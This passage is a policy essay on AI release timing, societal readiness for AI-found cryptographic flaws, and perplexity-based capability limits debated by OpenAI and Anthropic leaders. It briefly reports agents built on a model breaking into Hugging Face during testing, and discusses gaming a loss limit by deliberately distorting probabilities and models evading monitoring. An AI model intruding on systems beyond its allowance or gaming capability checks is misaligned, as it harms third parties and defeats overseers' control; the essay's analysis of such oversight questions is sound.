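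The objection has some force, but it applies less to a delay of a few weeks than to a permanent system. The preview's greater weakness is that nobody said publicly what had to happen before the wider release. An executive order of 2 June had asked agencies to set up a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days with a new model before its wider release, but the scheme did not exist yet. Critics told Fortune that the result was an informal licensing system with no published criteria and no appeal. With a condition such as "until the main browser makers have fixed the flaws that Sol found", OpenAI would have known when it could go ahead, and outsiders could have checked whether the delay did any good.

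Restricting which customers can use a model also does not limit the developer's own use of it. Two weeks after the preview began, agents running partly on GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing, which no list of approved customers would have prevented.

By late August, AI companies were themselves saying that society was not ready. In a letter on 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. OpenAI released Astra seven days later. It initially limited the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This restriction made the release less inconsistent with the letter, but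 a company that has publicly signed an estimate of the time left to prepare should explain how that estimate affected its release date.

Developers delay models because of their own shortcomings. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Both decisions concern developer readiness. To make a comparable decision about society's readiness, a developer would name a public defence and wait until it was in place.

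### The cryptographic weaknesses

Developers can also limit what they publish. In July 2026, Anthropic published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the findings did not affect any system in use. Cryptographers could therefore learn from the attacks without criminals gaining anything to attack.

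The discoveries announced on 5 December were different because they concerned cryptography that protects the internet now. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in its underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards cover cryptography meant to resist quantum computers, and they rely on different mathematics. The answer for everyone else is therefore to move to those standards quickly.

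An assessor should score the companies and society separately here, since one can do well while the other does badly.

| What to measure | Whose readiness | What the joint statement provides |
|---|---|---|
| Time from discovery to telling the US government | Developer | "Promptly", with no dates |
| Control of the findings | Developer | Restricted access; methods withheld |
| The companies' own move to the new standards | Developer | Due in the first half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
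| Other organisations' move | Society | No figures |
| Time a typical hospital or bank needs | Society | No figures |

The companies' conduct looks good. They told the government before the public, consulted it on what to disclose, tightened security around their most capable models and brought forward their own move by several years. They are also changing their models' safeguards so the models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The main gap is that they are keeping the exact dates of discovery to themselves, so nobody outside can check whether they acted "promptly". They may have a good reason, since the dates could help rivals judge how quickly they could make the same discovery. A confidential auditor could check the dates without publishing them.

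None of this measures how ready society is. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), said that a historic transition to post-quantum methods was already under way and that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography. His point is fair for methods that nobody has adopted yet, such as HAWK, but less reassuring for an organisation that still depends on the old ones. It doesn't quantify readiness either.

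The missing percentage needs careful definition. Suppose five large companies that carry 80% of a country's web traffic switch to the new standards. Measured by traffic, the country's switch is 80% complete, even if none of its 1,000 hospitals and waterworks has started. It would be better to count critical organisations and publish three shares: those that have listed where they use the old methods, those that have replaced them in their most important systems, and those that have finished. If 300 of the 1,000 had finished in early December 2026 and another 20 finished each month, the total would be 440 by the end of June 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would by then have moved all their own systems on schedule, while 560 of the country's critical organisations would still not have finished.

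Some information also needs protection long after an organisation has switched. An attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it once an attack becomes practical. An organisation is therefore late if

migration time + time the data must stay secret > time until attackers can use the weakness.

Cryptographers already reason this way about quantum computers. A hospital that needs three years to switch to new encryption, and whose records must stay secret for ten, is late unless attackers are more than 13 years from breaking its current encryption. This calculation applies only if the weaknesses affect encryption and not just signatures, and the companies haven't disclosed whether they do.

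Because of that silence, defenders have to treat everything old as suspect, when they could otherwise replace the weak algorithm first. The official warnings didn't help them much with that choice. On 2 December, three US agencies including the National Security Agency found no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, a separate NSA notice warned of a "significant threat" to the cryptography that guards sensitive data, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true, because a serious threat may be some way off. But a hospital's IT manager needs a date to work towards, and might find it more useful to know that two very well-resourced companies have given themselves about seven months.

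Secrecy can only help for a limited time because, as Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge, American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. If one of them made the discovery in, say, October 2026, and open-weight models trail by 3 to 12 months, others might be able to repeat it between January and October 2027. The right time to name the algorithm would then depend on both the migration figures and the progress of other laboratories, and a government can't weigh the two until somebody collects the migration figures.

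### Limits on capability itself

Some people would rather control how capable models become than make thousands of separate judgements about readiness. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may be relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

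Altman and Brockman argue that developers need shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in August, and they write that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

For a common measure they suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. If a model gives the correct token a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *n* places in a text, then

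loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that perplexity measures the process that produces most of a model's intelligence. He published OpenAI's figures even though they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. The losses below are from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and the other columns follow from them if the logarithms are natural.

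| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki's next range for new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki thinks models could contribute to breakthroughs in AI training as early as 2027. He proposes that developers stay below each common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

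### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One problem with a limit based on loss is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, and misses whatever the model gains later from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The later o3 scores 149, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that its loss is also roughly the same as GPT-4o's. Such a limit could even stop the wrong model. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网,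 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, points out that GPT-4.5 would reach the limit before o3 because it has a lower loss, even though it scores only 137.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick would be harder to spot. If a developer made its model give the correct token a thousandth of the proper probability in 1% of places, the loss would rise by

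0.01 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.07.

A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then appear to have a loss of 0.76. That difference of 0.07 is as large as the gap between Pachocki's last group of new abilities and the next. Auditors would probably find this if someone appointed them and they could read the training code and retrain the model.

Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

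The evidence on how much a perplexity limit would slow progress partly supports Kaplan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit just below that level would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models with the same underlying perplexity. Their capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On that estimate, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to closed models, especially if developers could improve them only at fixed perplexity.

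Halving the speed would still help anyone building defences a great deal. Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal for that reason, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They would prefer to limit progress in training methods too, because developers could otherwise keep finding better methods without using them, and capability could jump when the limit rose or a developer broke it.

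Companies' scores aren't comparable yet, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set. Kaplan suggests using both evaluators inside the companies and independent testers. He would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would measure danger better than loss alone, and testing whether models can evade monitoring would also give some evidence of whether a developer could notice its model misbehaving.

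### Why a limit on capability needs a measure of readiness

Even a perfect measure of capability would not be enough to decide whether to release a model. It would give *C*, the capability of the best systems, but not *R*, the most that a company or country can handle. *R* cannot be determined from a model's test results because it can change while the model stays the same. For example, a country can become more ready by moving its hospitals to new cryptography, or less ready by closing its paper-based offices.

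The number for a limit therefore has to come from somewhere else. Pachocki, Altman and Brockman would tie the first limit to people's ability to monitor models, which is mainly a matter of developer readiness. Their two principles don't include a test of whether hospitals, banks or workers could cope with the next level. Larsen and colleagues list inadequate societal readiness for self-improving AI as a further reason to slow down, alongside poor alignment and security, and an agreement could do the same.

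A rule might, for instance, bar developers from going below a loss of 0.70 until their monitors catch 95% of planted violations and until 90% of critical organisations have moved to post-quantum standards. These numbers are illustrative, but an auditor could check both conditions. The second would give developers a reason to help with the migration, since they currently have little commercial reason to help a small waterworks.

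It would also let one slow ministry hold up every developer in the world, including those whose models would help defenders most. A sensible agreement would keep such conditions for the few threats that would do very great harm and where more time would clearly help. It would let verified defenders use a model before the condition was met. It would also set a date for reviewing any condition that nobody was making progress on, so that governments and developers had to decide openly whether to pay for the missing defence, keep waiting, or accept the risk.
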